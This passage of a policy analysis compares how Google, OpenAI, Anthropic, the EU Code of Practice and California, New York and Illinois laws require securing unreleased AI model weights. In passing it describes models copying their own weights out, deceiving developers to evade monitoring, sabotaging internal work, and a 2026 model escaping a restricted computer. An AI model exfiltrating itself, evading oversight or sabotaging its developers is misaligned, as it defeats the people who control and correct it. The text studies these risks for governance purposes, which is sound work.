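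The warning only helps if Google runs the relevant tests early enough and has the security ready. Google says it might wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose specific measures. A company can add some filters quickly, but it cannot build an isolated data centre between a test and a launch. To reach the higher security levels, a company would have to start building long before it had a model that needed them.

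Google's SL3 recommendation applies only once a model has sped up AI development, by which time the model will have been in use long enough to affect the pace of research. Google may notice the acceleration without a formal test, from information about its own progress, but the weights could have been worth stealing as soon as the model could cause it. The SL4 recommendation depends on what a model can do, so it could apply earlier in a model's life.

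OpenAI relies more on a formal finding. Before deployment, staff report the test results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will "start to work on" safeguards before the formal finding, but this commitment sets no deadline for finishing them.

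*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for lacking a safety margin between test results and what a model might be able to do, and notes that the framework's previous version gave more attention to forecasting. The criticism matters for security because OpenAI itself regards test results as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It did so with its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests over the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. Detection and declaration were therefore only days apart, but this does not show how long Astra may already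 have had the ability.

### Three models that test the rules

The first hard case is a checkpoint that nobody has tested. Under its framework, Google accepts a model's risk if an assessment finds the model below the thresholds, and applies conditions if it does not. Neither rule covers a checkpoint that has not been assessed. Google's ordinary security still protects it, but the framework does not clearly require more.

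If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk during development, it will select "an appropriate checkpoint" for its framework to cover. Because OpenAI chooses the checkpoint, a dangerous version could exist before the one it selects. Anthropic's 2025 rule dealt with this better, but only once one of its models needed ASL-3 security. Anthropic would then compare later models with that one during pre-training, so a checkpoint could lead to a pause without a full set of weapons tests. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer has this rule. Its promise to maintain ASL-3 protections may well cover such a checkpoint in practice, but Anthropic does not specify when in training those protections must start.

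Anthropic's 2025 rule applied equally to a model the company never intended to release, because Anthropic was still storing it. Google would apply its security condition to such a model if it found that the model had reached a threshold, but its firm commitment to a full assessment depends on external deployment. Google could still discover some dangers in other ways, such as noticing that the model had sped up Google's own research.

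OpenAI's framework covers important agents that the company deploys only internally if they are a substantial advance in ability. A research model that is neither an agent nor intended for release might be covered only if OpenAI selects one of its checkpoints. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework leaves a different gap. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly deployed models. They have to include an internal model only if its risks from automated research, or from acting against its developers' intentions, could be much greater than those of models in earlier reports. They would not have to include an internal model just because it had unusual knowledge of biological weapons. Anthropic would still have promised ASL-3 protections for that model, but the public might not learn how well they worked for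 it.

A cloud provider that runs the model on its own machines may also hold a copy of the weights, as may an outside tester. Anthropic's 2025 framework required the company to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the ASL-3 standard, even if the partner used different safeguards. Version 3.4 of the framework has no equivalent clause, though the official responsible for the framework still reviews major contracts for consistency with it.

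OpenAI requires checks on suppliers and layered security that includes data centres. These practices should protect a copy held by a cloud provider, but OpenAI does not explicitly require every partner with the weights to meet its own standard. Google's security condition applies to "the model weights" and is not limited to copies in Google's buildings. However, Google may skip the full assessment for low-risk access by a few trusted testers if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. Outsiders could therefore use a model before Google has formally determined how strongly to secure it.

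### Models that add little risk, and other exceptions

A company may argue that it need not guard a model closely because an equally capable one is already public. This argument holds better when anyone can download the other model's weights, since a thief would then gain little by stealing similar ones. If the other model is available only through an interface, stolen weights would give a thief the same ability without the filters and account bans.

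Google's exception does not make this distinction. Google may lower its recommended security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than other "publicly available models that have weaker security applied". A model available only through an interface could fit that description if its developer guarded its weights poorly. Google reasons that stronger security would then have limited benefit. This reasoning is convincing if thieves can easily take the other model, but less so if nobody has stolen it yet.

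The main security condition has a broader exception. Google can either reach the recommended level or "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate. Its example is measures that match or exceed those protecting other models with similar abilities or risks, but Google could find its security adequate for another reason. The recommended levels are therefore closer to a default than a fixed minimum.

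Comparing security with that of rivals has two weaknesses. Companies keep many details of their security secret, so Google may not know exactly what it is matching. And if every company considers its security adequate because it matches everyone else's, the whole industry can stay below the level that Google recommends.

OpenAI has a narrower exception with more conditions. It may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim. These conditions should prevent two companies from repeatedly using each other as a reason to lower their requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness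 Framework* welcomes the conditions but doubts that OpenAI would keep them.

Anthropic had a similar exception in 2025. It might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act. Version 3.4 gives comparisons with competitors a larger role in ordinary decisions. When industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add relatively little to it. It must explain the comparison in a Risk Report. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company.

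Google's remaining exception applies when the company judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Until it publishes them, it may hold versions it has not finished testing, or versions without safeguards that it never plans to publish. Google allows the exception for further development as well as deployment and does not explicitly require testing to be complete. It could therefore decide early that a model was suitable for open release and apply less security while training continued. If later tests showed the decision was wrong, Google could cancel the release but could not recover a copy that someone had already stolen.

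## What does the law require for unreleased weights?

Companies write their own frameworks and can weaken them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now put some limits on what large developers can do. The EU's rules come closest to setting a minimum level of security. The state laws require a developer to publish its security practices and follow them, but let it choose how strong they are.

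### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may choose to sign, gives details. The Commission accepts the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and its enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act but can show this by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order recalls. Under the Act it can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever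 is higher.

Signatories promise to protect their models "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. The duty ends only when the company publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so it still applies after the company offers a model through an interface, or retires it but keeps a copy.

Each signatory must set a Security Goal that names the attackers its security is meant to stop. At a minimum, these must include insiders, as well as outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code describes the outside attackers as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure already in place. They are similar to the outside attackers in RAND's SL3. Under the Code, insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that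 try to copy their own weights.

A signatory must also include any other attackers it expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. A company whose model would interest foreign intelligence services should probably include them. The Code leaves that judgement to the company, though it requires every signatory to include criminals and insiders.

Signatories may also phase in the required measures as a model becomes more capable. This makes sense early in training, when a thief would gain little from the model. But the Code does not specify when full protection must be in place, so a company could argue about how much security a particular checkpoint needs.

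The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is narrower than Google's exception, because the other model's weights must be public. However, the Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths, such as when a model is worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at designing biological weapons.

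### What the Code asks companies to do

Under the Code, a company must keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy of unreleased weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices it does not manage. It must encrypt the weights in storage and transit with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. It may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, in memory that does not retain them afterwards. The Code calls for confidential computing "as appropriate", which allows for systems that cannot yet support it.

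The company must also authorise only the people and software that need access to the weights, and check the list at least every six months. It must review interfaces to the weights for security flaws, limit how much data they can output, and restrict how many people have less protected access. It must run background checks on employees and contractors who might reasonably obtain access to the weights. It must also run models in sandboxes, restricted environments meant to stop them from copying themselves out.

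These controls resemble RAND's, but the Code mostly leaves out RAND's numbers, such as its caps on how many people may have access. A signatory may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code requires regular outside security reviews and frequent red teaming "as appropriate", so companies have some choice about how thoroughly to test their security.

The company must describe its Security Goal and measures in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must explain how the measures meet the goal, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's. But the report is normally due by the time the company puts the model on the market, so the company's staff might use the model for months before the AI Office sees the report.

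The AI Office should hear about a theft much sooner, because signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. The Code includes exfiltration of weights in this category, whether by an outsider or by the model itself, and requires a report even if no one was hurt.

### Does the AI Act cover models still in development?

The Code covers development, but it is disputed whether the AI Act does. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

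On a broad reading of these exclusions, the Act does not apply to a model until its developer releases it, so a model used only internally might never come under the Act. The Code could not easily fill this gap, because its purpose is to help companies show that they comply with the Act. A signatory that broke a commitment in the Code before release could argue that it had broken no law.

The narrower reading relies on the Act's preamble, which calls for cybersecurity throughout a model's lifecycle, where appropriate, and mentions model theft. The preamble also exempts companies from their duties for some models used purely for internal processes, but adds that the relevant obligations should always apply to models with systemic risk.

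The exemption seems strongest for an unfinished checkpoint that only the training team uses. It is weaker for a finished model that staff use every day to write the company's software, because much of that work is not research on the model. A company that plans to release a model has a reason to protect it before release, since the Commission may ask about the model's history once it is on the market. The dispute therefore matters most for models that companies do not plan to release.

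### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, refers directly to unreleased weights. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers of these models that, together with affiliated companies, have annual revenue above $500 million.

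These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics. One is their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers both a hacker who copies a model and an employee who secretly alters one, for instance by training it to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase.

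The law does not define "unreleased". The most natural reading is that weights are unreleased until the company publishes them, so the clause would cover a model that customers can use only through an interface. Unlike most frameworks, the law does not make this duty depend on tests for dangerous abilities. It is less clear when the duty begins during training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much computing power.

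SB 53 does not require a particular level of security. A company only has to describe how it "approaches" securing unreleased weights, so a framework that described protection only against amateurs could satisfy the requirement. The company may redact details to protect its cybersecurity if it describes, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It may also lower its standard if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

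The law mainly adds a penalty for breaking the promises in a published framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the full text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but a company that ignored its own framework would also risk a public lawsuit. The law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance.

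The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must send a summary of any assessment of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. The law does not require them to describe weight security or state how many people can copy the weights.

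SB 53's rule for reporting stolen weights is much narrower than the EU Code's. Unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company then has 15 days from discovery to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights in March and the company finds out in April, before anyone has used the copy to cause harm. The Code would require the company to report the theft within five days, while this part of SB 53 would not require a report. If someone used the copy in September in an attack that injured people, the company would then have to report the incident, but the state would have lost five months to prepare.

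A theft by the model itself could be reportable sooner, because SB 53 has another category of incident that doesn't require an injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it.

The law's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which includes unauthorised access to weights that causes property damage or loss. These provisions protect employees who work on such risks when they report serious dangers or violations, but do not widen the company's own duty to report.

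### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's clause on unreleased weights almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

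New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, which should make a vague framework harder to defend. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, which it could use to get more information about weight security. But New York sets no minimum level of security and, like California, requires a company to report a theft of weights only if someone has been hurt.

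Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the same clause. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Parts of the law take effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework requirement, including the clause on weights, begins a year later.

Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking.

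The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework section, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Because the section requires a company to follow its own framework, the audit should show whether the promised controls on weights exist. But the law does not require the auditor to judge whether those controls would stop a particular attacker, so a company that promised only weak controls could pass.

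The table compares the four sets of rules.

| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level | Minimum set of attackers, with the rest of the goal left to the company | Company's own | Company's own | Company's own |
| When the security terms apply | Published July 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Theft of weights reportable without injury | Yes | Generally no | Generally no | Generally no |
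| Deadline for reporting an incident involving weights | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Regular summaries of internal-use risk | No separate summary; the report due at release describes how the company has used the model | Every three months, or another schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or another schedule the state accepts |
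| Maximum fine | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because leading developers operate across the country. For weight security, this standard requires companies to make disclosures and keep their promises, but it does not require them all to withstand the same attackers.

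### How OpenAI turns the duties into controls

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is its official framework under California's law and a public summary of the one it maintains under the EU Code. The document groups its security controls under four headings, covering unreleased weights, access through interfaces, insider threats and security assurance. The Code's appendix uses nearly the same headings in the same order.

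Under the first heading, OpenAI adds to the encryption and shared approval described earlier with multi-factor authentication, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and physical inspections. It limits interface access to authorised staff and regularly reviews their permissions. Its checks include red teaming, penetration testing (simulated attacks on its systems) and outside audits against general information-security standards.

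Unlike the Code, OpenAI's public list does not mention a register of every copy, the strength of the encryption, confidential computing or a six-month limit between access reviews. OpenAI may still use these measures, since it describes the list as incomplete and the Code lets companies remove sensitive details from public summaries. The AI Office is entitled to see the full framework, but other readers cannot tell which of these measures OpenAI uses.

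The Code also requires OpenAI to define the attackers it wants to stop. The explanation goes in the report to the AI Office, and the public version need only describe the security at a high level. California does not require OpenAI to name the attackers.

Some of OpenAI's statements are specific enough to enforce. If OpenAI stored unreleased weights without encryption, California's attorney general could argue that it had broken its own framework. The attorney general would have more trouble proving a breach of OpenAI's promise to use "appropriate" measures, or of its statement that it "may" monitor and log grants of interface access.

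OpenAI's choice of document may also limit what California can enforce. The clause requiring security controls for High models during development is in its Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law. It could therefore argue that the penalty for violating a company's framework applies only to the Frontier Governance Framework. The attorney general might reply that the two documents work together, since OpenAI says both describe its practices. The ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk could apply to either document.

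## Why did security become the main duty before release?

Three documents from 2023 established the idea that a company should guard a model's weights before releasing it. Leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July, Anthropic published its first framework in September, and the UK government published a paper on safety practices in October. The main argument to emerge was that someone could steal a dangerous model before its release, and nobody could then get it back. This is a good reason to secure weights early, but it does not explain why most safeguards against misuse could wait. Commercial interest, ready-made security standards and a focus on outside attackers probably all contributed.

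### The commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, including one on "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Companies promised to limit access to people whose jobs required it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment. The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released.

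These commitments already treated testing and security differently. For major public releases, companies promised thorough expert testing for dangerous abilities and public reports on the results. Their promise to protect model weights covered unreleased models. A company that kept a powerful model to itself would therefore have had to guard the weights, but it is less clear how thoroughly it would have had to test the model.

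Companies were to guard weights by a commercial standard, treating them as "core intellectual property" and protecting them like their most valuable trade secrets. The document lists national security among its general reasons for security, but its commitment on weights does not mention weapons or any level of model ability.

Two months later, Anthropic supplied a fuller safety argument in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which divided catastrophic risks into two classes. Deployment risks came from using a model and included misuse by customers and the company's own staff. Containment risks came "from merely possessing" a model. Anthropic's two examples of containment risk were a thief using a stolen model to make weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping by itself while the company was using it internally.

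This distinction also determined when each set of measures was required. The company needed containment measures before it could store a dangerous model's weights or continue training it, and deployment measures before anyone inside or outside the company used the model. Google's framework later tied misuse safeguards to external deployment instead.

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, a few days before an international summit on AI safety. The paper warned that some models may be dangerous to possess even if nobody deploys them, because the developer may be unable to keep the weights from a bad actor. It suggested that a company might need security measures even before using a model internally. It added that other models may pose a significant risk only if a company deploys them on a large scale or in a way it cannot reverse.

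The government presented the paper's practices as options and said that it was not setting policy. Researchers still used the paper as a benchmark. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, evaluated Anthropic's first policy against it.

### How containment came to mean protection against theft

Anthropic's original idea of containment included the possibility that a model might escape, but this had little effect on the measures the company adopted. In 2023 Anthropic expected that a model at its next safety level, ASL-3, would be unlikely to survive on its own outside the company, and that even simple security would stop it from stealing its own weights. Human thieves were a greater worry because they could use the model as a weapon. There was also a small chance that later improvements would allow a stolen model to survive and spread.

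Anthropic's containment measures for ASL-3 therefore dealt mainly with theft. The company also planned to limit who knew its training techniques and to develop tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

The company left most of the problem of escape to the next level, ASL-4, which it only sketched. It suggested that stealing an ASL-4 model should be prohibitively expensive for a state, even with help from many employees and the model itself. The developer would need positive evidence that the model would not try to undermine safety measures. Automated systems would monitor all use, including internal use, for attempts to copy the weights or interfere with training.

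In October 2024 Anthropic replaced containment with Security Standards, which protect a model, and especially its weights, from "unauthorized access, theft, or compromise by malicious actors". Deployment Standards still covered employees as well as customers. Neither category clearly covered a model that acted against its developer. Anthropic gave that risk as an example of what it might address later, and said it expected to require a strong argument about misaligned goals for models that could automate AI research.

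The same revision removed a model's ability to copy and sustain itself as one of the two triggers for ASL-3 protections. According to the change log in Anthropic's current policy, this ability then prompted only more testing and faster preparation, because the company had decided that the levels of the ability it first considered did not need ASL-3.

This narrowing was reasonable for the models of 2023, which could do little on their own. But it depended on a judgement about models' abilities that is now out of date. The early version of Mythos Preview that broke out of a restricted computer in 2026 was far more capable than the models Anthropic had in mind. The company's current policy covers sabotage by AI systems under a separate heading.

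Other developers and regulators have tied model escape more closely to weight security. Google says its security measures also protect against a model exfiltrating itself, and the EU Code counts such a model as an insider. The same measures can help against both outside theft and self-exfiltration, though a model already working inside the company may have ways around them that an outsider does not.

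### The argument from theft

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in order, but its steps are spread across the frameworks and the UK paper:

1. A thief can use a stolen model without the developer's safeguards.
2. Nobody can undo the theft.
3. A thief can steal a model before its release.
4. A developer must therefore secure a dangerous model's weights before releasing it.

Magic, which develops coding models, says in its framework, as quoted by METR, that its deployment safeguards generally work only while its models are "securely in our possession". A thief could run a stolen model without the developer's filters and monitoring. In 2023, Anthropic thought someone could almost certainly remove a model's refusal training for less than 1 percent of the cost of training the model. For GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, that would be less than $780,000.

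Theft before release can be worse still, because the developer may not have added the safeguards yet. Anthropic therefore applied its ASL-3 standard to any model that was dangerous at any stage of training, such as after pre-training but before it had learned to refuse harmful requests.

Losing the safeguards matters less if an equally dangerous model is already public, and Google takes this into account when it sets security levels. Anthropic refused to in 2023 because it feared that comparisons with other companies' models would start a race to the bottom. It measured danger against a world with search engines and textbooks but no other advanced AI. It would relax protections if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but not because another company's language model was equally dangerous.

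Google's approach gives a better estimate of the harm from one theft, at least when the other model's weights are public, but Anthropic's old rule was better at stopping companies from using each other's carelessness as an excuse. The disagreement matters least for the newest models, which may be more capable than anything the public can download. The White House commitments applied only to models more capable than any already released.

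The UK government advises developers to deploy models in small or reversible ways first, so that they can notice harm before it becomes too large or unavoidable. Theft removes this option because developers cannot recall a stolen copy.

However, the danger of a stolen copy may shrink as society builds better defences, which is part of Google's case for modest security on models that help with hacking. It may also grow, because the thief can apply new techniques to an old model. Misuse without theft could also cause permanent harm, for example if an employee used a model to help make a pathogen without copying its weights.

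A thief can steal a model's weights before launch, since they exist from the start of training. It is less clear how likely theft is compared with other routes to the same harm. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. According to the change log in its policy, this was because the weapons scenarios that concerned it involved large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. The company thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft.

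That comparison looks different before release because outsiders cannot yet reach the model to jailbreak it. Theft then makes up more of the remaining danger, even if it is no more likely. Anthropic's reasoning supports strong safeguards at launch more than it supports weak security beforehand.

Anthropic's second reason weakens the argument more. The company said the danger at its lower threshold for automated AI research generally did not depend on stolen weights, because the concern was that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company. Google is more worried about theft of such models, and both dangers could be real. But protection against thieves would not prevent sabotage by a model the company is already using.

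The argument about theft therefore holds for any model with which one thief could do serious harm. It shows that security must come before release, but not that security is enough. Much of the same reasoning applies to internal use, since employees can use a model before release, sometimes without safeguards, and could cause permanent harm.

Anthropic accepted this in its first policy. Its ASL-3 rules required automated detection of misuse both inside and outside the company. The company would keep records of all internal use for at least 30 days and monitor them for harmful requests or unexpected actions by the model. The argument from theft gives no reason to omit such controls, so it cannot explain why other frameworks delayed most misuse safeguards until release.

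### Other explanations

The best-documented explanation is that developers think of misuse as something outsiders do. Google defines misuse risk as harm by "threat actors" using models that it has deployed or that someone has exfiltrated. Such people can't use an unreleased model unless it is stolen, so preventing theft is enough. Google considers insiders separately and judges that its ordinary controls already deal with them.

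The thresholds encourage the same view, since many describe a model that helps people with limited training or resources do something they could not do before. There are far more such people outside AI companies than inside them, and only a few, partly vetted staff can access an unreleased model. This is a better explanation than the argument from theft for why misuse safeguards start late.

A company that guards its weights also protects a very expensive trade secret from competitors. The White House commitments make this connection explicitly, and Anthropic repeated it. In 2023 Anthropic did not believe that merely possessing the models it had then posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but it promised to protect their weights as core intellectual property, in keeping with its White House commitment. At least one company therefore had a duty to secure its weights before it thought there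 was a strong safety reason to do so.

This overlap plausibly made the duty easier for companies to accept, though this is an inference. Commercial interest cannot fully explain the duty. A trade secret is worth protecting whether or not it can help someone make a weapon, so commercial interest gives no reason to strengthen security when a model reaches a biological weapons threshold. A company would also tend to spend only as much on security as a theft would cost it, while much of the harm from a stolen weapons-capable model would fall on other people.

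Pressure for better security also came from the US government. According to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US cyberspace ambassador, warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models to get ahead. White House adviser Anne Neuberger said the government had already given leading AI companies cybersecurity briefings.

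These statements show what officials wanted, but not how much they influenced the companies. The officials were worried about rival states, yet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded state programmes aimed specifically at the company, and Google's most common recommendation is not meant to stop states. Government interest may have led companies to consider weight security without determining how strong it should be.

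Security teams could borrow methods that other industries had used for years. The UK government pointed companies to existing advice on computer security, staff screening and insider risk, and called established good practice a strong foundation for protecting AI. In 2023 Anthropic planned to use SOC 2, a common standard for auditing how companies protect data, and SLSA, a framework for preventing software tampering. It based its security measures on RAND's then-forthcoming work. In October 2024 Anthropic also planned to manage security risks in line with ISO 27001, an international information security standard.

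Companies had much less established practice to copy when they tried to show that a model itself was safe. The UK government observed in 2023 that researchers had no accepted tests for many important properties of models, and that the market for outside audits was young. In February 2026, Anthropic still found that ruling out that a model had reached its lower threshold for automated research required more subjective judgements than the company would have liked.

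Companies clearly used existing standards, but the claim that they prioritized security because those standards existed is an inference. Google comes closest to saying so. It applies RAND's levels to models that might automate AI research or act against their developers. It acknowledges that RAND did not design the scale for that case, but uses it as the most useful reference available. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is about preventing theft, so a company that starts from it will naturally write rules about theft.

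Companies have to start on security early because it takes so long to build. In 2023 Anthropic expected its ASL-3 commitments to require substantial effort and thought they might become relevant within a year or two. It put the standard into effect 20 months later. It thought ASL-4 security would probably need new research and several years of planning. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, told VentureBeat that existing models were less of a concern than those that might matter for national security within two years.

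The documents support this explanation well, but the fact that protections take a long time to build is only a reason to start building them before release. Requiring developers to finish them before release has to be justified by the danger of theft in the meantime.

Companies may also have avoided strict limits on internal use because those limits would slow their own research. Staff who test for dangerous abilities need models that will answer dangerous questions, and engineers who use a model all day would notice every false alarm. Anthropic loosened one requirement in October 2024, according to its policy's change log. For internal use and trusted users, it began requiring access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive expert testing it required for general access.

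Anthropic described the change as a way to fit safeguards to different settings and did not say it was trying to speed up research, so that motive is an inference. A more innocent explanation is that a small, known group of users may need different controls from the general public. Companies also accepted some limits that inconvenience researchers, including restrictions on who can access the weights.

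These early choices may have lasted longer because other companies copied them. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, as it had hoped. A company writing a framework in 2024 could copy a structure that already had a standard for protecting against theft, while the risks of internal use were still largely unsettled.

The focus on outsiders best explains the gap between security and misuse safeguards. Trade secrets and existing standards help explain why so many companies could agree on security in particular, but neither would have justified the duty without a real danger of theft.

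### Does early security cost too much?

The simplest objection is that security slows research, including research on safety. Google considers this slowdown when it chooses security levels. Meta set a broader limit in its 2025 framework. According to METR, it promised to protect a model at its Critical threshold against hacking and exfiltration only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

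Some evidence suggests that moderate security is affordable. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had put its ASL-3 protections in place at reasonable cost to its operations. This was the company's view of its own work, and it covered deployment safeguards as well as security, so it does not show what security alone cost. Better tools can also reduce the burden. The security measures Anthropic planned in 2024 included giving researchers easy-to-use tools that did not expose the weights.

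The objection is stronger at higher security levels. Anthropic warned that some of the protections in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action, and gave RAND's SL5 as an example. A company can postpone the most expensive measures until its models need them, but these measures take a long time to put in place, which limits how long it can safely wait.

### Does it favour secrecy and closed models?

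A duty to keep weights from outsiders is hard to combine with publishing them. Under Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, an ASL-3 model had to pass expert testing for catastrophic misuse before its weights could be released. Anthropic said passing might be difficult or impossible because users could remove the safeguards. But open models also have significant benefits for researchers, including those working on safety, and the UK government thought these might sometimes outweigh the added risk.

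The usual security measures can also make a company less open with its own staff. Anthropic used to require that all regular-clearance employees receive its unredacted Risk Reports. In July 2026 it lowered the requirement to at least 200 people, because some information important to judging the risks was too sensitive to share more widely. Other staff still receive a version with minimal redactions, but fewer employees can now check the company's full reasoning.

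Defenders of early security can reply that it applies before a company has decided whether to release a model's weights. A company that guards its weights can still publish them after testing the model and deciding that the benefits are worth the risk. If someone steals and publishes them first, the company loses that choice.

Outsiders can also study a model without holding a copy. The UK paper suggests that companies let evaluators fine-tune models and test versions without safeguards, through interfaces that prevent them from taking the weights. This answers much of the objection for official evaluators, but less of it for independent researchers, who would still need the company's permission and could examine only what the company allowed.

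### Does it help if rivals are careless?

Google calls the safety and security of advanced models a global public good and says its recommended security levels will have limited social value unless the whole field applies them. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year:

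- If nobody improves, the chance that thieves get at least one of the models is about 41 percent.
- If one company cuts its own chance to 1 percent, the overall chance falls only to about 35 percent.
- If all five do so, it falls to about 5 percent.

The company that improves its security alone pays the full cost and removes only a small part of the danger. But if its model is well ahead of the others, cutting the chance of theft from 10 percent to 1 percent removes nine-tenths of the danger from that model, whatever the other four companies do. The objection is therefore weakest for a new model that nobody else can match, which is often the kind a company holds before release.

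Rivals may also follow a good example. Anthropic points to the frameworks that other companies adopted after its own, and to laws in Europe, California and New York that now require such frameworks. But it admits that its thresholds did less than it had hoped to build agreement about the risks, and that governments have acted slowly.

Anthropic has given this objection more weight over time. In 2023 it expected to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. By 2026, ordinary competition from less careful companies was one of its main reasons for no longer promising to adopt the strictest protections on its own.

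The example of the five companies supports common rules more than it supports weak security, because the danger falls most when every company improves its security. Common rules might also make strong security cheaper. Anthropic suggests that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. They would still have to keep out criminals and any states that had not joined.

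## How has the duty worked in practice?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described what they did when a model seemed close to a capability threshold. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did so in August 2026, while its Astra model was still unreleased. Both companies acted before they had established that the model had a dangerous ability, because they could not rule it out. Their security would probably stop many criminals, but there is little public evidence that it would stop a determined state. Outsiders can check only parts of it.

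### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

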